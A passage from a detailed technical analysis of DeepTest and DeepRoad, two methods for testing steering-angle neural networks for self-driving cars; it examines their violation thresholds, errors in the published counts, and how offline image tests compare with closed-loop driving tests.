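The count from guided search is the least sensitive to λ. If DeepTest counted violations on the 1,339 images the search produced, 86% of them broke the rule at λ = 1, 61% at λ = 5 and 45% at λ = 10. The search starts from each image it keeps to make the next one, so alterations can build up until little of the original road is visible. Many of the steering errors are so large that they still count as violations when the tolerance is wider, but it is also less certain that the seed image's label is still correct.

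The published numbers contain a few errors. At λ = 4 and ε = 0.05, the count for simple transformations is listed as 4,884, which is the fog count from the same row. This can't be right, because the count at λ = 3 is 3,376, and raising λ widens the band, which can't add violations. The true figure must be at most 3,376 and at least 1,064, the count for the stricter ε of 0.04. The HTML version of the paper has the same error.

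The paper's text also swaps the rain and fog counts, giving 4,448 violations for rain and 741 for fog, and it lists 821 for guided search instead of 820. The table is right on all three, since its figures match the sums of the model-by-model results and the published total of 6,339.

### The choice of λ = 5 and ε = 0.03

Tian and colleagues use λ = 5 and ε = 0.03 for their total of 6,339 but do not derive either value. They say a developer can adjust both to balance false positives against false negatives, which doesn't explain why these values strike a good balance. They checked violations by hand only at these values, so the check can't show whether another pair would have worked better.

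The filter threshold affects only the simple transformations, but its effect on them is large:

| λ | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.04 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,666 | 18,520 | 23,391 | 24,952 | 29,649 |
| 5 | 95 | 171 | 330 | 382 | 641 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 23 |

The loosest filter gives almost seven times as many violations as the strictest at λ = 5, but less than twice as many at λ = 1. A looser filter includes settings that change the model's average error more, and these tend to produce the large errors that are still violations when λ is high. The count rises unevenly with ε because the filter includes or excludes all of a setting's violations together. At λ = 5, raising ε from 0.03 to 0.04 adds 52 violations, and raising it to 0.05 adds another 259.

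At λ = 5, the total number of violations ranges only from 6,104 to 6,650 as ε varies, because 6,009 of them come from fog, rain and guided search, which the filter does not affect.

The paper's claim that DeepTest found thousands of erroneous behaviors holds for every λ from 1 to 10. The exact count of 6,339 depends on the choice of λ and would have been 7,718 at λ = 4 and 5,528 at λ = 6.

### Why the simple counts fall so fast

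Large errors are usually much rarer than small ones, so most violations disappear early as the band widens steadily. The normal distribution, or bell curve, shows how strong this effect can be.

If a model's errors on unaltered images are normally distributed with a mean of zero, their standard deviation equals the RMSE. An image then breaks the rule when its error is more than √λ standard deviations from zero.

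| λ | Largest permitted error, in standard deviations | Unaltered images that break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 31.7% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 15.7% |
| 5 | 2.24 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 3.16 | 0.16% |

At λ = 1, almost a third of the unaltered images would count as violations. A transformation with no effect would pass the filter and add about 317 violations per 1,000 images. On this assumption, 74 such combinations of a model and a setting, out of 210, would be enough to produce all 23,391 simple violations. A count at λ = 1 is therefore a very poor measure of the effect of blur or brightness.

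The reported counts fall even faster than the normal curve predicts. Starting from 23,391 violations at λ = 1, the curve predicts about 1,870 at λ = 5 and 115 at λ = 10, but DeepTest reports 330 and 3. The curve fits much better if the errors on the altered images are only three quarters as large as the baseline RMSE, in which case it predicts about 370 and 3. The errors could be smaller if the seed images came from easier stretches of road than the images used for the baseline.

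The good fit means that ordinary errors could produce a pattern much like the published one. It doesn't prove that the alterations were harmless, because the counts combine three models and an unknown number of settings, and three quarters is only a value that fits. The number of unaltered seed images already outside the band at each λ is missing, but anyone with the predictions could count them using the same inequality.

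Tian and colleagues report that the average error was much larger on violations than on their seed images. However, they present that comparison before they introduce the filter, so it may include drastic alterations, such as 30-degree rotations, that the filter later removed, and may not describe the 330 violations that remained.

The filter adds a second reason for low counts at high λ. The earlier calculation, which limited violations to 30% of Chauffeur's images at λ = 5, also works for other models and other values of λ. A setting passes only if its average squared error is at most MSE_orig + ε, and each violation has a squared error above λ × MSE_orig, so the share s of violations must satisfy

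s < (MSE_orig + ε) / (λ × MSE_orig)

With ε = 0.03, and with the published baselines read as MSEs, the limits are:

| Model | Baseline error | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rambo | 0.05 | no limit | 32% | 16% |
| Chauffeur | 0.06 | no limit | 30% | 15% |
| Epoch | 0.10 | no limit | 26% | 13% |

Fog, rain and guided search have no such limit. At λ = 5, 61% of guided-search images broke the rule, about twice the share the filter would have allowed for a simple transformation.

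The limits are much weaker if the published baselines are really RMSEs, as the contest scores suggest, and the filter used true MSEs. Chauffeur's MSE would then be 0.0036, and a setting could raise it more than ninefold, to 0.0336, and still pass. At λ = 5, the formula would limit Epoch to 80% and put no limit on Chauffeur or Rambo.

Under either reading, the filter can account for only part of the drop. The limit at λ = 10 is a tenth of the limit at λ = 1, but the simple count falls by a factor of almost 8,000, so most of the drop must occur because large errors are rare.

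### Most violations come from one model in fog

The counts by model, at λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, are very uneven.

| | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published baseline error | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.05 | |
| Simple transformations | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 |
| Guided search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 |
| Total | 1,092 | 393 | 4,854 | 6,339 |

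Rambo's fog images account for 65% of all violations, and their share is larger at λ = 10. Chauffeur and Epoch together had 336 fog violations at λ = 5, and they can't have had more with a wider band. At least 2,465 of the 2,801 fog violations at λ = 10 must therefore be Rambo's. Without those, the total at λ = 10 would be at most 999, too few to support the claim of "thousands".

Epoch, the least accurate of the three models, has the fewest violations, and Rambo, the most accurate, has the most, as one would expect from a rule that gives less accurate models wider bands. The band could plausibly explain why Epoch has fewer violations than Chauffeur. Holding Epoch to Chauffeur's absolute tolerance would require lowering Epoch's λ from 5 to 3 if the published baselines are MSEs, or to 1.8 if they are RMSEs. If Epoch's counts rose at the same rate as the combined counts, it would have about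 1,300 violations at λ = 3 and 3,200 at λ = 2, both above Chauffeur's 1,092. This estimate is rough because Epoch's own errors may follow a different pattern.

The width of the band can't explain the differences between Rambo's and Chauffeur's violation counts. Rambo's band is narrower by 9% or 17%, depending on whether the baselines are MSEs or RMSEs, but Rambo has 20 times as many violations in fog and only a twenty-fourth as many in rain. A narrower band can only add violations, so Rambo must have performed much better than Chauffeur on the rainy images, unless the two models were tested on very different ones.

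A likelier cause is that Rambo steers by the differences between consecutive frames. Fog lowers the contrast of every frame, which shrinks those differences. If they became too faint, Rambo would lose most of its steering information, while a model that uses whole frames could still detect the road. Disturbing the differences does not seem to be enough to cause many violations, however. Rain streaks that change from frame to frame should also disturb them, yet Rambo had only 27 violations in rain. The public code could not confirm the cause, because ARiSE-Lab's listing has no script for adding fog or rain.

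The simple transformations tested Rambo differently from the other models. For five of the seven transformations, ARiSE-Lab's script alters the difference between frames instead of the frames themselves. If a real scene were uniformly brighter, the extra brightness would be the same in each frame and would mostly cancel out when Rambo subtracted one frame from the next. The script adds the brightness after the subtraction, which gives the network an input that steady lighting would not produce. Rambo's 15 brightness violations are therefore hard to compare with Chauffeur's 97.

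Enlargement hardly changes Rambo's input. The script enlarges the whole picture without cropping it, then shrinks it to the network's fixed input size before subtracting one frame from the next. Chauffeur's script also shrinks the picture back, which may be why neither model has any reported violations from enlargement. Epoch's script always cuts 200 rows of pixels off the top before resizing. Those rows hold less of the scene in an enlarged picture, so Epoch's input changes, and it has 10 reported violations from enlargement.

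Guided search can give Rambo motion that was not in the recording, because the script picks slightly different settings for the three frames in each group. Rotations of 10, 11 and 12 degrees, for instance, make the scene appear to turn. This artificial motion may partly explain why Rambo broke the rule on 77% of its guided-search images, compared with 35% for Chauffeur and 29% for Epoch. The search also differs for Chauffeur, where the script picks two alterations at each step but applies the second to the starting image, so the first has no effect.

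Comparing one model's counts across alterations can help separate the errors an alteration caused from those the model already made. Chauffeur has 3 violations from blur and 97 from brightness. A very slight blur hardly changes a prediction, so a seed image already outside the band should count as a violation at most of the mild blur settings. With only 3 blur violations, there can't have been many such seed images, so the extra brightness probably caused most of the 97.

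Epoch's figures look different, with 27 violations from blur, 32 from brightness and 35 from shifting the image. If Epoch's steering was already badly wrong on three unaltered seed images, and all ten settings of each transformation passed the filter, those three images would produce about 30 violations per transformation. The transformations themselves may therefore have contributed very little to Epoch's counts.

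### Neighboring frames are not independent tests

ARiSE-Lab's script for Chauffeur uses consecutive seed frames, numbers 2,100 to 3,099 of the HMB_3 recording. The scripts for Epoch and Rambo take every fifth frame up to frame 5,000, so they don't pick seed images at random either. The released scripts may differ from the ones that produced the published counts, but the Chauffeur script appears to belong to the same experiment because it saves its results in a file named after the 70,000 images.

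If HMB_3 runs at the contest's usual 20 frames per second, Chauffeur's seed images cover about 50 seconds of driving, and those for Epoch and Rambo cover a little over four minutes. Differences between Chauffeur and the other two could therefore reflect the road as well as the model. Comparing the models on only the 200 seed images that all three share would remove this problem, but not the differences in how the scripts alter the images.

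The selection also affects how much evidence each violation provides. Two consecutive frames show almost the same scene, and Chauffeur's predictions for them share 99 of their 100 input frames. If the model gets one badly wrong, it will probably get the next one wrong too. Ten neighboring frames at ten brightness settings could produce 100 violations from half a second of driving, so all 97 of Chauffeur's brightness violations could come from one such mistake.

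A thousand consecutive frames therefore contain much less information than a thousand random ones. If errors typically lasted for 20 frames, the sample would carry roughly as much information as 50 independent images, and the margin of error on any failure rate would be more than four times as wide as the usual formula gives. Taking every fifth frame reduces the overlap for Epoch and Rambo, but their seed images are still only a quarter of a second apart. Counting each run of consecutive violations once would better estimate how many separate mistakes the models made.

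## Does DeepRoad use the same rule?

DeepRoad uses a different rule. It compares two predictions by the same model, one for the seed image and one for its snowy or rainy version, and counts a violation when they differ by more than a fixed number of degrees. The rule doesn't use the human label or the model's usual error, so accurate and inaccurate models get the same tolerance.

### One bound for every model

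Zhang and colleagues count an image i as a violation if

|DNN(i) − DNN(τ(i))| > ε

where, as before, τ(i) is image i after the change of weather, and ε is the fixed error bound. (This ε has nothing to do with DeepTest's ε, which filters out transformations.) They counted violations with ε at 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees, and they give no reason for choosing those values.

The formula is the same in the February 2018 preprint and the September 2018 conference paper, but the preprint may have encouraged the confusion with DeepTest. There, Zhang and colleagues relax the requirement of exact equality "similar with prior work", citing DeepTest, although the two rules are similar only in having a tolerance. The conference paper omits that remark. Both versions also describe DeepTest as checking whether a model behaves consistently on original and transformed images, which fits DeepRoad's comparison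 better than DeepTest's.

With DeepTest's multiplier, DeepRoad's Chauffeur model could have been off by almost twice as much as its Autumn model without a violation. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* gives RMSEs on the contest's test set of 0.049 for Autumn and 0.092 for Chauffeur. With λ = 5, the largest permitted errors would be 0.11 for Autumn and 0.21 for Chauffeur, or 2.7 and 5.1 degrees on the 25-degree scale.

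The conference paper adds another threshold, but it applies to images instead of angles. A separate component measures how far a new image is from the training images and rejects it if the distance exceeds the threshold. In a trial on real images, a threshold of 2.5 would have rejected all the rainy ones, 85% of the snowy ones and 21% of the sunny ones. The violation counts do not depend on this component, since the preprint has the same counts without it.

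### Where the two rules disagree

The table below applies both rules to four made-up images, each with a human label of 0.10 on a scale where 1 means 25 degrees. The model is Rambo, which only DeepTest examined. If we read Rambo's published baseline as an MSE, DeepTest with λ = 5 limits the squared error to 0.25. DeepRoad's bound is 10 degrees.

| Prediction on seed image | Prediction on transformed image | Squared error against label | DeepTest | Shift between predictions | DeepRoad |
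|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.0025 | passes | 0.75° | passes |
| 0.52 | 0.10 | 0 | passes | 10.5° | violation |
| 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.27 | violation | 0.25° | passes |
| 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.36 | violation | 14.5° | violation |

When the prediction moves from 0.52 to 0.10, the model steers much too far on the dry road and happens to be exactly right in the rain. DeepRoad reports a violation, and the model is unstable, but the bad prediction is the one for the unaltered image. When the prediction moves from 0.61 to 0.62, the model is badly wrong in both kinds of weather. DeepTest reports the error even though the rain barely changed the prediction, while DeepRoad misses it. These results would be the same with the narrower band that the contest scores suggest, or with labels in radians.

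Both disagreements happen only when the model predicts poorly on the seed image. If it predicts the label exactly, its error on the transformed image equals its shift, and the two rules can disagree only if their tolerances differ. Otherwise, the sizes of the error and the shift differ by at most the error on the seed image. Autumn's RMSE of 0.049 is about 1 degree on the 25-degree scale, or 3 degrees if the labels are in radians. For a model that accurate, comparing with the label instead of the seed prediction would rarely change the result at a 10-degree bound, except on images where the shift is already close to 10 degrees.

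DeepRoad's comparison needs no labels, but it favors models that respond weakly to the image. A model whose predictions always stayed within 5 degrees of straight ahead would have no violations at any of the four bounds, even if it steered badly on bends.

### How DeepRoad makes snow and rain

DeepRoad trains a network to add snow to road photographs using UNIT, an existing method that learns to translate between two sets of images without matching pairs. Such pairs are hard to collect because both photographs must be taken from the same spot on the same road, one with snow and one without.

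For each kind of weather, UNIT has an encoder, which turns an image into a compact numerical code, and a generator, which turns a code back into an image. Both kinds of weather share the same codes, so a tree-lined bend should have the same code in sunshine and in snow. To add snow to a sunny image, DeepRoad encodes it with the sunny encoder and decodes the result with the snowy generator.

Training pushes the networks toward several goals at once:

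- An image that UNIT encodes and decodes without changing the weather should come back as it was.
- Generated images should look real to a discriminator, a further network that learns to tell them from genuine ones.
- An image translated from sunshine to snow and back again should match the original.

The round trip encourages UNIT to preserve the road and the trees, because lost details are hard to restore. None of these goals involves the steering angle, so the lane could move slightly without any direct penalty. UNIT also translates each frame separately, and its training does not require the snow to be consistent from one frame to the next.

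Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 snowy frames from 29 minutes of YouTube footage and 1,000 rainy frames from 69 minutes. The preprint's references list one video of a drive through snow in Greenville, North Carolina, and one for rain, titled "Rain on a car roof 1 hour ASMR". The team skipped nearly identical frames, manually removed those showing windshield wipers, and cropped and shrank all the images to 320 by 240 pixels.

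With so few sources, the generator may learn features of a particular video along with the weather. In one generated snow scene, Zhang and colleagues point out a fairly dark sky and light on the road ahead of the car, which would suit a winter morning. A model that steers differently in this scene could be reacting to the darkness instead of the snow. Zhang and colleagues had no measure of realism they trusted, so they printed examples for readers to judge.

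### The counts from 10 to 40 degrees

Both versions of the paper have the same violation counts:

| Weather | Model | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
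| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

Widening the bound from 10 to 40 degrees cuts the combined violation count for Chauffeur and Rwightman by 89%, from 6,539 to 738. The total for all three models falls by only 31%, from 23,453 to 16,256, because Autumn's counts are most of the total and hardly change. Autumn accounts for 72% of the violations at 10 degrees and 95% at 40.

Autumn has the most violations and Rwightman the fewest in every column, for both kinds of weather. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that DeepRoad can measure how robust different models are. But Autumn and Chauffeur both ranked above Rwightman in the contest, which would suggest the reverse. Rwightman may cope better with bad weather, or it may respond less to the image. The violation counts can't distinguish these explanations, but Rwightman's error against the human labels on the same images could.

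The ranking is less certain in rain than in snow. In snow, Chauffeur has at least 14 times as many violations as Rwightman at every bound. In rain, it has four times as many at 30 degrees, twice as many at 20 and 1.1 times as many at 10, where the difference is only 54 frames. At 20 frames per second, that is less than three seconds of driving, so a single mistake could account for it. If the trend in rain continued, Rwightman would have more violations than Chauffeur at a bound of 5 degrees.

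Whether snow or rain appears harder for Rwightman also depends on the bound. At 10 degrees, Rwightman has almost twice as many violations in rain as in snow, but at each wider bound it has fewer in rain than in snow.

Violation counts are hard to compare across weather conditions because Zhang and colleagues do not report how many images they tested in each. They list two sunny Udacity recordings, with 15,212 and 5,614 images. *Deep Steering* (Chi and Mu, 2017) identifies the shorter one as CH2_001, the test set for Udacity's contest, but its list of contest recordings has none with 15,212 images. Autumn's 11,635 violations in snow exceed the number of images in the shorter recording, but its 5,279 in rain could have come from either.

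The failure rates depend considerably on which recording was used. If the snow count comes from the longer recording alone, Chauffeur's rate in snow at 10 degrees is 32%. Its rate in rain is 13% with the shorter recording and 5% with the longer one.

### Autumn's strange results

Autumn has 5,279 violations in rain at all four bounds, so every rainy image that changed its prediction by more than 10 degrees changed it by more than 40. If the images came from the 5,614-frame recording, the prediction changed by more than 40 degrees for 94% of them and by 10 degrees or less for the other 335.

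The snow results have a similar gap. Autumn's prediction shifted by between 10 and 20 degrees on only 33 images, but by more than 40 degrees on 10,239. If the team tested the whole 15,212-frame recording, it shifted by 10 degrees or less on another 3,577. Chauffeur's counts in snow fall steadily as the shifts get larger, with 2,734 images between 10 and 20 degrees, 1,012 between 20 and 30, and 440 between 30 and 40.

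Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn did badly because it is a purely convolutional network that makes no use of past frames. But they also describe its input as optical flow, the apparent motion in a scene, which requires at least two frames. In their review of the contest entries, Oinar and Kim explain that Autumn's network takes a weighted average of several previous optical-flow images, so it does use past frames, although it has no learned memory like Chauffeur's. A lack of memory would also not explain the missing shifts between 10 and 40 degrees.

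The optical flow itself could be the problem. UNIT translates each frame separately, so the snow or rain may change between frames in ways that do not match the car's movement, and Autumn might register that flicker as motion. Oinar and Kim describe a related weakness in models that rely on optical flow alone, which can register a jolt to the camera on an uneven road as a change in the car's direction. The flicker explanation is a conjecture, and averaging several flow images should remove some of the flicker.

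Tests with a driving simulator fit the flicker explanation, because a simulator draws consecutive frames of the same moving scene. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* matched real sunny recordings with simulated ones that had similar steering angles. Prediction error differed between the real and simulated recordings by an average of 0.027 for Autumn and 0.079 for Chauffeur. The paper suggests that Autumn's preprocessing made it less dependent on the texture of real images. It then tested both models on 50 random scenes that could include rain, snow or fog. Each model had an average error of at least 0.1 in 24 of them. The scenes also varied in road layout and traffic, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of weather, but it gives no sign that Autumn is far more fragile than Chauffeur.

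A fault in the test setup would better explain the gap. DeepRoad's formula treats a model as taking one image at a time, but Autumn needs a sequence, and the paper does not describe how the team supplied the earlier frames. If the program paired a rainy frame with a dry one, for example, the optical flow between them would be meaningless. The program may also have run Autumn on only 5,279 rainy images, with Autumn's output stuck at an extreme value for all of them. The identical counts could also be a mistake in the table, but none of these explanations is established.

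The saved predictions would show whether Autumn's output was stuck. UNIT can also encode and decode a sunny image without changing the weather, which would serve as a control. If Autumn's predictions still jumped by 40 degrees on those images, the rain could not be the cause.

### What does a 40-degree shift mean?

On DeepTest's scale, the front wheels turn at most 25 degrees in either direction, so two predictions can differ by at most 50 degrees. To differ by more than 40, one must be more than 15 degrees to the left and the other more than 15 degrees to the right. If rain changed a model's prediction from straight ahead to fully left or right, the shift would be only 25 degrees, and the model would pass at both the 30-degree and the 40-degree bound.

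Autumn's rain count is impossible on that scale if the images came from the contest's test set. Autumn would need to predict more than 15 degrees on all 5,279 dry seed images, but the recording has too few sharp bends:

- The labels in the test set have a root mean square of about 0.208, a figure that Chi and Mu also obtained.
- Autumn's RMSE is 0.049, so the root mean square of its predictions can be at most 0.208 + 0.049, or about 0.257.
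- On this scale, 15 degrees is 0.6. The share of predictions beyond it can be at most 0.257²/0.6², or 18%, which is about 1,030 images.

This assumes that Autumn performed as well on the dry images for Zhang and colleagues as it did in the later study. If so, the rainy images came from another recording, some predictions exceeded the 25-degree limit, or the degrees do not refer to the front wheels.

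*Controlling Steering Angle for Cooperative Self-driving Vehicles* (Valiente, Zaman and colleagues, 2019) provides further evidence that the labels describe the steering wheel. It treats the labels in Udacity's training recordings as steering-wheel angles in radians. According to the caption of a chart of these angles, the chart shows only those between −1 and 1. This implies that others lie outside that range, which would be impossible on the 25-degree scale. Valiente and colleagues may have assumed the unit, but that would not change the range of the numbers.

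DeepRoad does not specify whether its degrees refer to the steering wheel or the front wheels. The table shows how much this matters for a car that should be going straight, assuming the same approximate dimensions as before.

| Bound | Front-wheel angle, if the bound refers to the steering wheel | Radius of the resulting curve | Radius if the bound refers to the front wheels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.7° | 245 m | 16 m |
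| 20° | 1.3° | 122 m | 8 m |
| 30° | 2.0° | 82 m | 5 m |
| 40° | 2.7° | 61 m | 3 m |

As steering-wheel angles, all four bounds are movements a driver might make on an ordinary road. The 10-degree bound is a little below the 12 degrees that Chi and Mu used to select frames with noticeable steering. As front-wheel angles, even 10 degrees is a very tight turn, and 40 degrees is farther than the car's wheels can turn.

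The conversion into degrees also affects DeepRoad's failure counts, because DeepRoad sets its error bound in degrees. A 10-degree bound corresponds to a shift of 0.40 in the model's output if an output of 1 means 25 degrees, but 0.17 if the output is in radians. If DeepRoad multiplied the outputs by 25 when they were in radians, its reported bounds of 10 and 40 degrees were actually 23 and 92 degrees at the steering wheel.

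## Does a violation mean that the car would drive badly?

A violation does not necessarily mean that the car would drive badly, because it is an error on one image, and a moving car can recover from one bad steering command. A car can also leave its lane through a series of errors that are each too small to count as violations. Tian and colleagues judged almost all of DeepTest's violations to be real errors, but they looked at images, not driving. Researchers who let the models drive found that image tests and driving tests often give different results.

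### DeepTest's own check for false alarms

Tian and colleagues inspected the 6,339 violations they counted at λ = 5 and ε = 0.03. They judged 130 of them (2.1%) to be false alarms, in which the model's steering was safe.

| False alarms | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | All three | Share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple transformations | 5 | 14 | 8 | 27 | 8.2% |
| Rain | 12 | 0 | 11 | 23 | 3.1% |
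| Fog | 6 | 0 | 28 | 34 | 0.8% |
| Guided search | 3 | 0 | 43 | 46 | 5.6% |
| Total | 26 | 14 | 90 | 130 | 2.1% |
| Share of violations | 2.4% | 3.6% | 1.9% | 2.1% | |

Rambo has the most false alarms but the lowest false-alarm rate, because it has so many violations in fog and DeepTest accepted nearly all of them. Without Rambo's fog images, the overall rate would be 4.6%. Some of the smaller groups had much higher rates. For example, DeepTest counted 11 of Rambo's 27 rain violations as false alarms.

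DeepTest calls its check "subjective and approximate", though the researchers all reviewed the images and agreed on the false alarms. They were judging their own tool and, unlike Deng and colleagues in a later survey, did not ask outside drivers. If the labels are steering-wheel angles in radians, DeepTest's 25-degree scale would also have made every error look more than six times as large as it was at the front wheels.

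The check covered only whether the steering was safe, so it can't show that the alterations caused the errors. It also included only the images that DeepTest had reported, so it gives no estimate of how many failures DeepTest missed. For example, a rule that reported only the ten worst errors would probably have no false alarms, but it would miss almost all the failures.

For the same reason, the check can't establish that 5 is a better multiplier than 4 or 6. If anything, it supports a narrower band. Raising λ to 6 would remove 811 violations, of which at most 130 could be false alarms, so at least 681 would be errors that the check classified as real. Lowering λ to 4 would add 1,379 violations, which nobody checked. Most of them may well be real, since at most 16% of the violations between λ = 5 and λ = 6 were false alarms.

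### Letting the model drive

Researchers call testing on a recorded drive offline or open-loop testing. Whatever the model predicts, the next image comes from the route that the human drove. In online or closed-loop testing, the model controls a real or simulated car, so each prediction affects the next image.

Ul Haq, Shin and two colleagues compared the two methods using PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. Their first study, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, tested Autumn and Chauffeur on 50 random scenarios. In the extended study, they added Komanda, the contest winner, and used 90 scenarios so that every pair of values for the 32 scenario settings, such as weather and road type, would appear together at least once.

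They tested each model twice in every scenario:

1. **On fixed images:** The simulator generated a sequence of images and calculated the correct steering angle for each from the shape of the road. The researchers took the average size of the model's errors, without squaring them. The model failed if this average was 0.1 or more, which they read as 2.5 degrees.
2. **While driving:** The model steered the simulated car, and the researchers recorded how far it strayed from the center of the lane. The model failed if the distance reached about one meter.

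| Study and model | Passed both | Failed only while driving | Failed only on images | Failed both | Tests disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, Autumn | 4 | 22 | 0 | 24 | 44% |
| 2020, Chauffeur | 9 | 17 | 0 | 24 | 34% |
| 2021, Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 | 46% |
| 2021, Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 | 63% |
| 2021, Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 | 60% |

In the 2021 study, nearly all the disagreements were driving failures that the image test missed. The models failed 224 of the 270 driving tests, and the image test detected only 74 of those failures. When a model failed the image test, it also failed the driving test in 74 of 76 cases. The two exceptions were close to both limits, and Ul Haq and colleagues attribute them to short roads that ended before the car had drifted far enough to fail. The 74 out of 76 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models failed 83% of all the driving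 tests.

The researchers also looked for conditions in which the less demanding image test would be enough. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, they found no rule that predicted when the two tests would agree with more than 71% accuracy. Their most accurate rule predicted disagreement on curved roads, where Autumn's two results differed about 95% of the time.

The size of the gap depends on the limit for the image test, which looks too generous. Ul Haq and colleagues calculated that a steering error of about 2.5 degrees would carry a car one meter off center in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. That holds for a car traveling in a straight line 2.5 degrees off course, but turning the front wheels by 2.5 degrees puts the car on a curve that would take it almost four meters off center in that time. An error of about 0.65 degrees, or 0.026 on their scale, would be enough for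 one meter. The three models' average errors on the contest's own test images are between 0.034 and 0.055, so all of them would fail at that limit even in sunshine. The researchers report that halving their limit to 0.05 still left many disagreements.

The unit of the labels could also have affected the driving test. If the models had learned steering-wheel angles in radians and the simulator turned the front wheels 25 degrees for an output of 1, every command would have turned them more than six times as far as it should have. That might help explain why models that did well in the contest failed so often.

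Neither study tests DeepTest's rule directly. DeepTest checks one image at a time, while Ul Haq and colleagues averaged the error over a whole drive. A few very large errors could produce several violations without raising that average to 0.1.

### How small errors build up

In one of the scenarios, the model's error was below 1 degree on every image, yet the car strayed more than 1.5 meters from the center of its lane. This can happen because a steering error changes the car's heading, and the wrong heading then carries the car sideways. If the error stays the same, the sideways distance grows with the square of the time.

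Suppose a car is driving on a straight road at 30 km/h with its front wheels turned half a degree too far to the left. This steering error is about the largest that DeepTest allows Chauffeur at λ = 5, on the most likely reading of the published figures.

| Time | Images at 20 per second | Heading error | Distance from the center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 20 | 1.5° | 0.1 m |
| 2 seconds | 40 | 2.9° | 0.4 m |
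| 3 seconds | 60 | 4.4° | 1.0 m |
| 4 seconds | 80 | 5.8° | 1.7 m |

The car is a meter off center after 60 images, none of which counts as a violation. If the errors had alternated between left and right, they would mostly have canceled out, and the car would have stayed close to the center. DeepTest and DeepRoad treat both cases alike because neither rule depends on the order or direction of the errors.

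Suppose the model makes one error ten times as large, turning the front wheels by 5 degrees for a single image, and then steers correctly again. That is about 75 degrees at the steering wheel, which would be a violation at every tolerance that either team used. But the error lasts only a twentieth of a second, in which the car moves about 3 millimeters sideways and its heading changes by 0.7 degrees. Even if the model didn't correct the heading, the car would drift only 10 centimeters in the next second. In practice the effect would be smaller, because a steering motor can't turn the wheel that far so quickly.

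Whether a steering error leads to bad driving depends on whether the model can recover from it. Once the car is off center, its camera films the road from a position that may be rare in recordings of careful human driving. A model that has learned to steer back will correct the error, but one trained without such views may make a larger one. Testing on a recording of normal driving can't show which of these a model will do.

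### Does a lower error mean better driving?

A model with a lower prediction error is often not the better driver, as Codevilla, López and colleagues found in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018). They trained 45 models in CARLA, a driving simulator, varying the amount of training data, network design and training method. They measured each model's steering error on recorded images and then had it attempt 25 trips through a town.

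They compared the two results using a correlation coefficient, which, ignoring its sign, ranges from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for a perfect one. These figures are for an unfamiliar town in unfamiliar weather, after the researchers discarded the worse half of the models on each error measure.

| Measure of error on recorded images | Correlation with successful trips |
|---|---|
| MSE, front camera | 0.39 |
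| MSE, front camera, recordings with deliberate steering disturbances | 0.54 |
| MSE, front camera and two side cameras | 0.77 |
| Average absolute error, front camera | 0.61 |
| Share of images with an error above a set fraction of the correct angle, front camera | 0.64 |
| Share of images with the wrong choice of left, right or straight, front camera | 0.65 |

The MSE from a single front camera, which is the basis of DeepTest's tolerance, was the weakest predictor. The side cameras helped most. They show the road from angles that a well-driven car rarely sees, so they test whether the model can recover.

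One of the better measures is a tolerance rule that neither DeepTest nor DeepRoad uses. It allows an error in proportion to the correct steering angle, so it is strict on straight roads and more lenient in bends. When Codevilla and colleagues compared models that differed in only one respect, the model that scored best on this measure was also the best driver in 10 of 12 cases, compared with 6 for the MSE. Scaling the tolerance with the angle may not be the main reason for the improvement, because the plain average error correlated with driving quality almost as well.

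In the familiar town, one model had an MSE of 0.0005 and completed 60% of its trips, while another had an MSE of 0.0012 and completed 96%. Of two models with similar errors on the recordings, one completed most of its trips, and the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction.

Codevilla and colleagues expected the build-up of errors to matter, because random errors should make a car wobble slightly while a steady bias should make it crash. But adding up the errors over consecutive images did not predict driving quality any better than the plain average. Build-up may therefore be only part of the explanation. A single mistake at a junction can also end a trip, yet it barely changes an average over thousands of images.

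### A challenge to the simulator results

In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) make the most direct challenge to Ul Haq and colleagues' findings. They argue that averaging the error over a whole scenario hides the failure. If a model drives well for a minute and then leaves the road within three seconds, the minute of good driving dominates the average. They also note that the simulator's autopilot and the model follow different routes, so the correct angles come from images that the model never received while driving.

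To avoid both problems, Stocco and colleagues examined only the three seconds before a failure. They trained versions of Autumn and Chauffeur to drive a small radio-controlled car around an 11-meter track, and a simulated copy of the car around a simulated track. Then they altered the camera images with effects such as noise, blur and fog until the car left the road, producing 72 failed runs. For each of the last 63 images before a failure, they found the most similar training image from the same part of the track and used its label as the correct angle. They report that the image test and the driving test mostly gave the same result, and that errors built up in most of the sequences that ended in failure.

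This is good evidence that large errors usually come just before a car leaves the road. It is much weaker evidence that image tests can predict failures, because the researchers had to know when the car failed before they could choose the three seconds. Someone with only a recording has no failure time to work from. The evidence on false alarms is also weak, since it comes from four laps with unaltered images.

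### Altered images in a full-size car

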